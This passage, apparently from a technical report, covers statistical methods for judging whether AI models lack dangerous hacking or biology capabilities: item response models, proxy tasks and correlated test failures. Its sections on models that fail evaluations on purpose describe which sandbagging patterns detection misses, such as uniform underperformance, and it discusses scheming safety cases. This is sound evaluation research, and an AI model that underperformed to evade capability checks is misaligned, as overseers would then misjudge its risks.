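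The uncertainty can be large. In the June 2026 version, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. Because these intervals overlap, the order of the two models was uncertain from the index alone, even though both were well studied.

Epoch AI also counted a score of 65% on ExploitGym as full marks, because many of the software flaws in the benchmark don't allow the required attack. Without this correction, the benchmark would have looked harder than it is. Impossible tasks in a stand-in would widen its apparent gap to the proxy in the same way.

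The index could still help test claims about which challenges are harder. Epoch AI enters AISI's four levels of hacking challenge as separate benchmarks, so the fit gives each level its own difficulty. Evaluators could check whether those difficulties rise in the order the experts chose. But they shouldn't use the index to compare the long-term pace of progress in hacking with progress in general, because Epoch AI rescales the specialised indices to rise at the same overall rate as the general one.

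### FUSE, a scale for hazardous knowledge

FUSE comes closer to a dangerous capability. Jin and colleagues gave 12 commercial models 3,773 four-option questions in biology and chemistry. They used a one-parameter model with an allowance for guessing:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model with no knowledge still gets a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing. When the item response model allows for this, a correct answer to a hard question raises the ability estimate less than a correct answer to an easy one, because it is more likely to have been a guess.

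Twelve models are too few to estimate a separate discrimination for each of 3,773 questions, so Jin and colleagues fixed every discrimination at 1. This was reasonable, but it means the study can't detect questions whose success curves cross.

The ability estimates look reliable. When Jin and colleagues left out one model at a time and recalculated the difficulties, the ranking of the models hardly changed. With thousands of questions, errors in individual difficulties mostly cancel out. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 answered 79.5% of the questions correctly and had an ability of 1.21, while GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 44% correctly and had an ability of −4.09.

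But a claim about ordering depends on the individual difficulty estimates, which are much weaker. Jin and colleagues calculated each one from the share of the 12 models that answered correctly. If four models got a question right, its difficulty is 2.1. If three did, the share is 25%, which is no better than guessing, and the formula is undefined. For those questions they substituted a share of 25.1%, which gives a difficulty of 6.6. One model's answer can therefore change a question's difficulty by 4.5 units. Substituting 25.01% would have given 8.9, so the top of the scale depends on an arbitrary choice.

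Most of the questions also aren't about anything dangerous. Jin and colleagues classed only 304 of the 3,773 as specific to a hazard, and the rest test ordinary science that an attacker would need first. Eleven of the 12 models were less accurate on the 304 questions than on the whole set, and the average drop across all 12 was 3.8 percentage points. This would mildly support the average version of the ordering claim if the ordinary questions were a proxy and the hazardous ones a stand-in for the harmful step. But Jin and colleagues weren't testing an ordering claim, and answering hazardous questions is very different from carrying out the harmful step.

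### Tasks that nearly every model fails

The stand-in is usually one of the hardest tasks in the study, so its difficulty is among the hardest to estimate. The table shows how precisely results from 40 independent models determine a task's difficulty, assuming that every model has a known ability of 0 and every task has a discrimination of 1.

| Models that pass | Best estimate of difficulty | 95% interval |
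|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 0.0 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| 4 of 40 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| 1 of 40 | 3.7 | 1.9 to 7.4 |
| 0 of 40 | None (infinite) | 2.3 upwards |

A small change in an item's difficulty would noticeably change the number of passes when half the models pass it. If none pass, a difficulty of 5 fits the results about as well as a difficulty of 50, so the results set no upper limit on the estimate. Testing more capable models would then help far more than testing more models of similar ability, because the more capable ones would have a real chance of passing.

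The difficulty estimates also tend to be too high. Ho and colleagues think this is true of the hardest benchmarks in their study, where most scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero. Chance can also inflate the estimates when the panel of models is small. If ten models of ability 0 attempt a proxy with a true difficulty of 2.5, there is about a 45% chance that all ten fail, and the proxy's estimated difficulty would then be infinite. Broken tests, refusals and small budgets also raise the estimates.

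All of this makes the ordering claim look stronger than it is. Suppose the proxy has a firmly established difficulty of 1, and one model in 40 passes the stand-in. The best estimate of the gap is 2.7, so evaluators would expect about 7 models to pass only the stand-in for every 100 that pass only the proxy. At the lower end of the interval, the gap is 0.9, and they would expect about 41. An evaluator who reported only the best estimate could therefore understate how common such cases are by a factor of about six. Calculating the gap from the lower end of the stand-in's interval and the upper end of the proxy's is safer.

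*CWE-bench* (2026) reports hard tasks well. It gave 11 AI agents four attempts at each of 250 security tasks and fitted a Rasch model to the results. It estimated that 66 tasks were harder than the strongest agent's ability, with a 95% interval from 48 to 78, and marked the tasks that every agent always solved and those that no agent ever solved. The interval shows how uncertain that count is, and the marks show which tasks' positions on the difficulty scale have the least support.

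If a task is "harder than the strongest agent's ability," that agent would succeed less than half the time, but may still succeed sometimes. An agent that succeeded 40% of the time would have an 87% chance of at least one success in four independent attempts.

### Regularisation

Discrimination has a similar problem. If every model above a certain ability passes a task and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimated discrimination is infinite. This can easily happen by chance in a small panel. Evaluators usually address it with regularisation, which penalises extreme values. In Bayesian terms, they start with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before they see the results, and only strong data can move an estimate far from it.

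Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much priors help. They split the AI models randomly into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. Then they took the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second. The questions from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, kept 28% of their discrimination without priors and 68% with them. For HarmBench, a similar benchmark, the figures were 38% and 76%.

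Those percentages matter because overestimating discrimination makes exceptions look rarer than they are. If the difficulty gap is 2 and both tasks have an estimated discrimination of 3, evaluators would expect one model to pass only the stand-in for about every 400 that pass only the proxy. If only 28% of that discrimination is real, the true value is 0.84, and they should expect one for about every five. Anyone who picks the proxy with the highest discrimination from a long list should therefore estimate its discrimination again on models that weren't used to choose it.

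The estimated difficulty of the task that none of the 40 models passed depends heavily on the prior. With a prior centred on 0, the estimate is 2.6 if the standard deviation is 1 and 4.4 if it is 3, even though the test results are the same. Evaluators should report the difficulty under several reasonable priors, and they shouldn't rely on an ordering claim that holds under only one of them.

### Does difficulty depend on the panel?

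A deeper objection is that these difficulty estimates reflect the panel of models as much as the tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* argues that item response parameters are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which AI systems and benchmarks the researchers include. Epoch AI acknowledges a mild form of this problem in its own index, where a model's score can shift slightly as Epoch adds other models and benchmarks, even if the model's own results stay the same.

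In theory, if the Rasch model's assumptions hold, the difficulty gap between two tasks is the same for any panel of AI models, and the choice of panel affects only the zero point and the precision. With real AI models, the assumptions hold only approximately. A panel of mostly coding specialists could make a software proxy look much easier than a biology proxy, while a panel of science models could show the reverse. The objection that results depend on the panel is therefore correct to the extent that the data depart from the Rasch model. Evaluators can investigate this by refitting the Rasch model with different panels.

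The alternative is to rate each task against a fixed standard. *General Scales* has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, branches of knowledge and volume of work. Each runs from 0 to 5 or more, with descriptions and example tasks for every level. The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and they tested 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is based on how its success falls as the demands rise, so it doesn't depend on any other model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that AI has made this approach practical because language models can rate tasks cheaply and evaluators can ask an AI system thousands of questions, which they usually couldn't do with a person.

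The volume scale accounts for the difficulty a proxy gains from having many parts. Ten simple sums require no more advanced mathematics than one, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A red team that judged such a proxy by its hardest part would underestimate its difficulty.

Evaluators also have to decide how the demands combine. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) keeps the rated demands fixed and estimates a model's abilities from its passes and failures. It distinguishes compensatory tasks, in which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, from bottlenecked tasks, in which it can't. Failing a proxy for a single skill supports the claim that a model can't do a task only if that skill is a bottleneck. If good planning can compensate for a poor memory,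 a model that fails a memory test may still manage an attack.

Ratings on fixed scales depend on the people who write the descriptions and the language model that applies them, rather than on the panel. They are still judgments about what makes a task hard, and such judgments have a poor record when two tasks are close in difficulty. Where a panel contains both passes and failures, its results are better evidence of the order of difficulty. The ratings are most useful for tasks that no model has passed, where evaluators need a prior anyway. A prior based on a task's rated demands is easier to defend than an arbitrary one, provided that the ratings correctly predict the order of difficulty of tasks that some models can already do.

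## Checking whether one difficulty scale is enough

An item response model will rank a proxy and a stand-in by difficulty even if no single ranking holds for every AI model. The ranking can mislead if the two tasks' success curves cross, if the AI models differ in more than one ability, or if a model fails on purpose. Evaluators can check for each of these problems, but the checks often require more AI models than a study of dangerous capabilities has.

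### Success curves that cross

From the fitted discriminations and difficulties, evaluators can calculate the ability at which two tasks' success curves cross. With the proxy's discrimination and difficulty written as α_P and δ_P, and the stand-in's as α_S and δ_S, that ability is

(α_P δ_P − α_S δ_S) / (α_P − α_S).

Suppose the proxy has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1, and the stand-in has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 1.5. The curves cross at an ability of 0.83, so the proxy's lower difficulty is not enough to support the ordering claim.

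| Ability of the AI model | Chance of passing the proxy | Chance of passing the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0 | 12% | 32% |
| 0.83 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 88% | 56% |

Here the proxy is harder than the stand-in for the weaker models, whereas in the previous section's example it was harder only for the strongest. The weaker models usually fail the proxy, so evaluators would call them incapable. An evaluator might even prefer this proxy, because high discrimination is normally a sign of a good test question. But the stand-in's flat curve means that success on it depends heavily on luck, so weak models sometimes succeed.

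Evaluators can also check for a reversal without relying on the formula. They can rank the models on all the other tasks, divide them into bands of similar ability, and compare the two pass rates within each band. This takes many models. At an ability of 0, about 8% of models would pass only the proxy and 28% only the stand-in. Evaluators would need 60 to 70 independent models close to that ability to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A panel of 40 models spread across the whole range would probably miss it.

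When the estimated discriminations are nearly equal, small changes in them also move the crossing point a lot. If the proxy's discrimination were 0.6 instead of 2, the curves would cross at −1.5, and the proxy would be harder only for very weak models. At 0.4, they would cross at 3.5, and the proxy would be harder only for very strong models. Reporting the range of crossing points consistent with the data is safer than reporting a single best estimate.

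Translating a task can change its discrimination. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted separate item response models to translations of the same questions, using results from about 100 open models. For arithmetic problems in 11 languages, they compared the rankings from different languages on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination.

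Dhar and colleagues also found that translation changed the difficulty of individual problems. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, 48% of the arithmetic problems were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift was 1.14 units, which is more than the gap between a proxy of difficulty 1 and one of difficulty 2. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with translation. Still, evaluators should calibrate the exact version of the proxy they plan to use.

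### More than one ability

Suppose the proxy mainly requires reverse engineering and the stand-in mainly requires planning. A model that plans well but is poor at reverse engineering could fail the proxy and pass the stand-in, no matter how far apart the two tasks are on a fitted scale.

How often a model passes the stand-in but fails the proxy depends on how strongly the two abilities correlate. In a simple example, half of all models pass the proxy, 16% pass the stand-in, luck plays no part, and both abilities follow a bell curve. If the abilities correlate perfectly, every model that passes the stand-in also passes the proxy. At a correlation of 0.8, about 3.5% of the models that pass the stand-in fail the proxy, and at 0.5, about 20% do.

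To look for a second ability, evaluators can fit one scale and examine the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. Even a broad scale like the one Ho and colleagues fitted leaves some residuals. If a model scores above its predictions on every coding task and below them on every biology task, one number doesn't describe it well. Evaluators can search for such patterns systematically with factor analysis and related methods, which find a small set of hidden abilities that accounts for most of the variation in scores.

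Early results suggested that very few abilities would be enough to explain most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Researchers usually find a scaling law, which predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it, by training a series of models of different sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used the scores of 77 existing public models on standard benchmarks. A single component, which they interpreted as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding one for reasoning and one for programming brought the total to about 97%.

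Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability, but within each family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models, and found that programming ability mattered most for those predictions. This gives some hope of learning about complex tasks from simple ones. But an ordering claim is about two particular tasks, and their order may depend on the fifth of the variation that general capability doesn't explain.

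In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argued that the dominant component is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns used scores from 4,395 open models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 sets of reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis found one factor that explained 72% of the variation shared by the problem sets. When Kearns added model size to the analysis and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, judgments about meaning (such as spotting sarcasm), and keeping track of several steps.

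Kearns credits this partly to accounting for model size. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the result is probably mostly due to the curve. The new abilities also predicted unseen problem sets only slightly better than Ruan and colleagues' method, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

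Kearns is right that model size matters, though. When small and large models are in the same panel, nearly every score rises with size, and one ability seems to explain almost all the differences in scores. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between problem sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Evaluators making a claim about a new frontier model should therefore repeat the analysis with only the strongest models in the panel, where differences in specialty may matter more than differences in size.

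Safety behaviour fits a single scale much less well. In the study of 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, although they consider only two of them well established. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher score on one benchmark often went with a lower score on another. Capabilities usually rise together, so these figures probably exaggerate how badly a single scale would fit a set of hacking tasks.

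*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) supports that view. Paquin and Jain analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other subjects. Treating the two abilities as separate improved predictions of held-out answers, so the difference is real, but with a correlation that high the earlier calculation gives practically no exceptions.

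However, the correlation is an average over models. Most models were about equally good at both groups of subjects, differing by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations better at science and mathematics than at the other group. A claim that an ordering holds for every model has to hold for specialists like this one too, so evaluators should look at the most lopsided models in the panel as well as the correlation.

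### Tasks that are harder for one developer's models

A single task can also be harder for one group of models than for another group with the same overall ability, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. The groups could be two developers' models, or models trained with and without practice at using a command line. A model without that practice might have the knowledge needed to break into a server but fail a proxy that requires long, exact commands.

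The usual check is the Mantel–Haenszel test, which sorts the models into bands of similar ability and compares the two groups within each band. The bands are essential because one developer's models may do worse on a task simply because they are weaker overall. Suppose that at equal ability, developer A's models pass the proxy 70% of the time and developer B's pass it 40% of the time. The odds of passing are 2.33 for A and 0.67 for B, a ratio of 3.5. In the Rasch model, the logarithm of this ratio is the difference in difficulty, so the proxy is about 1.25 units harder for B's models. If the stand-in is equally hard for both groups and is 1 unit harder than the proxy for A's models, then the proxy is harder than the stand-in for B's models.

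In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied the test to HarmBench, one of the benchmarks of harmful requests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. To see how large a difference chance alone could produce, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developers didn't differ. On 13 of the 398 requests, the real difference was larger than that, even though the models had the same overall tendency to refuse.

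HarmBench combines direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues suspect that a model's response to the copyright requests depends mostly on which texts it memorised in training, rather than on how readily it refuses. When they scored the three types separately and matched the models within each type, the number of requests showing a difference fell from 13 to one. The single score had apparently matched models that weren't alike. But they point out that the separate scores come from the same requests they were testing, so matching on these scores may have hidden a real difference between the developers.

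Paquin and Jain found many more affected questions. They compared other families with Llama models of the same ability and classed 30% of the questions as noticeably easier or harder for Yi models, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. They had far more models than Stewart and colleagues and used a different standard for flagging a question, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Their 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of base family and size, so some of the differences may be quirks of a few base models.

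A panel for a dangerous capability would usually be too small for this test to detect much difference between developers' models. If forty models are split evenly among five developers, each developer has only eight. If six of one developer's models pass the proxy and three of another's do, chance could easily produce the difference (p = 0.31), even before matching the models by ability. Evaluators therefore can't treat a non-significant result as evidence that the proxy is equally hard for all developers' models. They could pool several similar proxies, such as all those that require exact commands, and test whether the whole group is harder for one developer's models.

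### Models that fail on purpose

The estimates of ability and difficulty assume that the models were trying to pass. A model that deliberately fails the proxy looks less capable than it is. If it belongs to the panel, it also makes the proxy look harder.

Person-fit statistics can sometimes reveal this. They measure how likely a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. For example, if a model passes two of four tasks with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1, its estimated ability is 0 whichever two it passes. A model of that ability has a 41% chance of passing only the two easy tasks and a 0.1% chance of passing only the two hard ones. The second pattern therefore suggests that something other than ability affected the results.

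Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a statistic of this kind on 196 HarmBench requests. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models had to follow this instruction throughout, others only in the category of harm where they were weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic then flagged at least 80% of the selective cases with each of the three prompts. But each rate comes from only 10 or 11 runs, and eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 44%.

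When the models followed the instruction on every request, the statistic caught only 35% of them. The Rasch model shows why this case is so hard. Suppose a model of ability θ reduces its chances on every task as if its ability were lower by an amount *c*. Its chance of passing a task of difficulty δ is then

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *c* − δ)),

which is exactly the chance for an honest model of ability θ − *c*. The two models produce the same patterns equally often, so no test based on the pattern alone can tell them apart. A cruder strategy, such as deliberately failing a random 30% of all tasks, is easier to detect because the model will fail tasks that are trivial for it.

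To catch uniform changes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniform cases, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of the runs of each kind. A new model has no earlier honest result for comparison, so evaluators might instead use the relationship between training compute and ability that Ruan and colleagues found within model families, and investigate a model that does much worse than expected from its training compute. A low score of this kind would be weaker evidence, because a failed training run could also cause it.

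These results may not carry over to capability tests. HarmBench measures whether a model refuses, so the extra caution raised the models' scores, whereas a model hiding a dangerous capability would lower its score by failing tasks it could do. The models in the experiment were also following a simple instruction. A model that had learned to hide its abilities could choose its failures to match those of a weaker model, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they haven't shown that their methods would catch a model trained to evade them. Cutting the test from 196 requests to 100 made little difference in their experiment, but a suite of hacking tasks may have far fewer than 100 tasks.

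A model's score on a multiple-choice test can also suggest that it is underperforming on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a principle from clinical tests for faked impairment. Somebody who doesn't know the answers will score about as well as chance, so somebody who scores much worse must know them and be avoiding them. On 40 questions with four options, a guesser gets ten right on average and has about a 0.5% chance of getting three or fewer. But small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that picks the same letter every time scores close to chance, so the test doesn't detect it.

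Evaluators can look for this by shuffling the answer options and checking whether the model's choices follow the letter or the content. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B spread its answers almost evenly over the letters when answering honestly but favoured certain positions when told to underperform. A more sophisticated model could imitate both a plausible score and the normal spread of letters. Capture-the-flag challenges have no answer options, so neither clue is available there.

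A broken test, a refusal or an unusual set of skills can make a model fail an easy task and pass a hard one, so this suspicious pattern doesn't prove that the model failed deliberately. An exception to the ordering claim has the same pattern, because the model fails the supposedly easier proxy and passes the supposedly harder stand-in. Evaluators who remove flagged models from the panel before counting exceptions could therefore delete the evidence against their own claim. They should first rerun those models and read the transcripts, and they should keep every exception they can't explain.

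### What to do when a check fails

If the panel shows signs of a second ability, evaluators can split the scale and estimate each ability separately. It is best to choose the split before looking at the results. Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench's existing three categories predicted held-out responses better than groupings generated by their software. Splitting makes the estimates less certain, since a scale with a quarter of the tasks has about twice the uncertainty. If the split puts the proxy and the stand-in on different scales, evaluators can't compare their difficulties, and a model's failure on the proxy would support an inability claim only if the proxy's ability is a bottleneck for the harmful step.

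If the proxy itself is the problem, for instance because one developer's models struggle with its command format, evaluators can repair or drop it. They should report how many proxies they dropped and why, and test the rest on new models, because keeping only the proxies without exceptions partly means keeping those that had none by chance.

Narrowing the claim works when the order holds for the models that matter. If the curves cross at 0.83 and the proxy is harder below that point, narrowing helps little, because the claim would cover only models above 0.83 and most models that fail the proxy are below it. The evaluators would do better to find another proxy. They can also limit a claim to the developers or training methods in the panel, but the claim would then not cover a model trained in a new way.

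None of these changes helps if the model failed on purpose, because a better scale can't recover an ability that the model didn't show. If evaluators suspect this, they should treat the model's failures as missing results until further elicitation, such as fine-tuning on successful attempts, gives them reason to think that the model is trying.

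## Requiring several dissimilar proxies to fail

A model that fails one proxy because of a fault in the test, or on purpose, may still show its ability on another. Evaluators can therefore adopt a stricter rule and claim that a model lacks a capability only if it fails every proxy in a varied set.

This also makes the ordering claim easier to defend, because evaluators only have to show that a model that can do the harmful step would pass at least one proxy. A model then counts as an exception only if it passes the stand-in but fails every proxy.

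A pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a good proxy is easier than the harmful step. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Similarly, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes OpenAI's "High" risk rating as a conservative posture that early-warning "canary" results may trigger. After a pass, a developer can still argue that its safeguards are good enough, but not that the model is incapable.

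### When one failure is enough

Requiring several dissimilar proxies to fail is stricter than necessary if each proxy tests something every attack needs. If an attack needs both a working exploit and a way to avoid detection, a model that can't write the exploit can't carry out the attack, however stealthy it is. The rule makes more sense when the proxies measure the same ability in different ways, or when they cover different routes to the harm.

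Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches Critical, the highest cybersecurity rating, if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Evaluators who want to show that a model is below Critical have to rule out both abilities.

Google DeepMind used the opposite logic in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to argue that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). It claimed that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation, so a model that lacked either would be safe.

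Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. They cite two cases in which nobody had to hide anything: the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Evaluators should therefore treat failure on one proxy as sufficient only if they can show that every attack requires the step it tests.

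### How a common cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose a model that can do the harmful step fails each of three proxies with probability 0.2. If the failures are independent, it fails all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Using all three proxies together would then miss one capable model in 125, compared with one in five for a single proxy.

Engineers have learned not to trust this kind of multiplication. A plant may have three pumps so that it can survive the loss of one or two, but a flood can stop all three at once. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, suggests the β-factor model for such cases. In this model, β is the share of each unit's failures that come from a common cause, a single factor that makes all the units fail together. If a capable model fails each of *n* proxies with probability *p*, then

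P(fails all *n*) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

If the probability of failing each of the three proxies is 0.2, and a tenth of that probability comes from a common cause, the probability of failing all three is 0.02 + 0.18³, or about 0.026. If half of it comes from a common cause, the probability is 0.1 + 0.1³, or 0.101.

| Number of proxies | No common cause | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
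| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

The chance of missing a capable model never falls below βp, however many proxies the evaluators add. Two independent proxies miss fewer capable models than a hundred proxies with a β of 0.5. After the first few proxies, evaluators gain more by removing common causes than by adding tests.

The β-factor model assumes that a common cause affects every proxy or none. Risk analysts for nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which also cover causes that disable only some units. For example, a missing display might spoil two graphical tasks but not a third that uses only text.

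Differences in ability have a similar effect, even when nothing is wrong with the tests. Suppose half of all capable models fail each proxy 35% of the time and the other half fail each one 5% of the time. The average is still 20%, but the chance of failing all three is (0.35³ + 0.05³) / 2, or about 2.2%. Nearly all the models missed this way are from the weaker half.

The β-factor model comes from reliability engineering, and nobody appears to have estimated β for tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators couldn't estimate it well from a panel of ordinary size. In the invented panel of 40 models, 12 passed the stand-in. If β were 0.5, there would still be a 28% chance that none of those 12 failed all three proxies. Evaluators would need 29 independent capable models, none of which failed all three, to reject a β of 0.5 at the 5% level.

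Pairs of proxies are more informative because more models fail two proxies than three. Among capable models, failures on two proxies would correlate at about 0.08 if β were 0.1 and about 0.44 if β were 0.5.

### Common causes for AI models

| Common cause | How a capable model fails several proxies | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent setup | The software around the model ends runs early or loses track of earlier work | Run each proxy with at least two setups |
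| Refusals | The model declines anything that looks like an attack | Test a version without safeguards |
| Shared task format | Every proxy demands exact commands or the same answer layout | Vary the format and the scoring |
| Tool fault | The test environment lacks a display or blocks a necessary download | Have a person or another model complete each proxy in the same environment |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model recognises the tests and fails them on purpose | Use the checks in the previous section and fine-tune the model on successful attempts |

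Varying the proxies gives the least protection against deliberate underperformance, because a model that is trying to look weak can fail tasks of every kind. Barrett and colleagues note that Google DeepMind hadn't ruled this out. They also judged the company's stealth tests to be less independent than one would expect from their number. They considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment.

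*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found a similar problem in a safety case that builds on Google DeepMind's, where two of the inability claims rest on the same proxy method rather than on independent evaluations. The paper says many of the weaknesses it lists would be fatal to a case that relied on inability alone, but they matter less here because the case depends mainly on control measures. It also says there is good reason to drop the inability argument altogether.

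A shared answer format can change the results of several tests at once. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, some of which had also been used in an earlier study with some of the same models. On four benchmarks that compared a free-text answer with an exact label, the two studies' model rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten others. Desai and colleagues think the rankings differed because the earlier study showed the models example answers and theirs didn't. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these figures are rough. If the four benchmarks had been proxies, a capable model could have failed all of them by formatting its answers wrongly.

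### Choosing proxies that differ

Evaluators can get variety by using different kinds of test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes tests of the knowledge a model can convey, tasks the model carries out as an agent, and trials of how much it helps people. Tests that look different may still fail for the same reason, and evaluators can check for this with a method from psychology.

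*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) points out that every test combines the trait it is meant to measure with a method of measuring it. Two tests may agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. To tell which, researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations.

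In an example from Campbell and Fiske, pupils' ratings of another child's courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of that child's honesty, but only 0.13 with the child's courtesy score on a word-association test. The ratings apparently reflected the method much more than the trait.

Evaluators could do the same by testing two skills (finding software flaws and avoiding detection) in two formats (written questions and agent tasks), which gives four proxies. The table shows invented correlations across a panel of models.

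| Pair of proxies | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (written) and finding flaws (agent) | Skill | 0.45 |
| Finding flaws (written) and avoiding detection (written) | Format | 0.70 |
| Finding flaws (written) and avoiding detection (agent) | Neither | 0.30 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, two tests of the same trait by different methods should have a correlation clearly above zero. Second, that correlation should be higher than the one between tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, it should be higher than the one between tests that share only a method. Fourth, the traits should be related to each other in the same way whichever methods the researchers use. The invented proxies meet the first two requirements but not the third, because tests that share only a format correlate more strongly than tests that share only a skill. An evaluator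 who relied on the two written tests would have much less protection than they might expect from the names of the two skills.

Desai and colleagues adapted this design to AI benchmarks, though not to tests of dangerous capabilities. They estimated how much a shared concept and a shared scoring format each raised the correlation between model rankings on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Format had about twice the effect of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they sorted the benchmarks into only two formats, those graded by another language model and all others, a shared concept no longer raised the correlation.

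Conversely, proxies with different formats or names can test the same skill. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted one ability scale to both, then a separate scale to each, and compared how well the two approaches predicted held-out answers. Separate scales improved the AUC by 0.011 for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were therefore no easier to tell apart than the two reasoning benchmarks.

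Kearns uses a standard equation that helps to explain this:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is a model's scores on a set of tests, f is its underlying abilities, L contains the weight of each ability in each test, and e is error. If a multiple-choice test and a hacking exercise give nearly the same weights to the same abilities, they test the same thing in two formats, and a model that lacks those abilities will usually fail both.

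Testing the same abilities in a second format is useful if every route to the harm needs those abilities, because it protects against faults in the first format. It doesn't help with routes that need other abilities, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Evaluators therefore need to test an ability for each route, using at least two formats for each ability.

Raw correlations between proxies are hard to interpret because strong models do better than weak ones on almost everything. Desai and colleagues didn't remove this effect of general ability, but suggest doing so in future work. Evaluators can remove it by correlating the proxies' residuals from an item response model. A positive correlation between residuals means that models that unexpectedly fail one proxy also tend to fail the other.

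Evaluators have to estimate each model's ability from tasks other than the proxies. If they use only the three proxies, each model's residuals add up to roughly zero, so the residuals will have an average correlation of about −0.5 even if the proxies are independent. The correlations are also imprecise with few models. With 40, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. Each proxy also has to be relevant to the harmful step, because an irrelevant task, such as a chess problem, would probably produce a correlation near zero too.

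Some shared causes of failure don't show up in these correlations. If a blocked download makes two proxies impossible, every model fails both, and there is no variation to correlate. The panel results also can't reveal a cause that affects only the new model, for example if it is the first to recognise that it is in a test.

### Judging GPT-6 Astra by evasion alone

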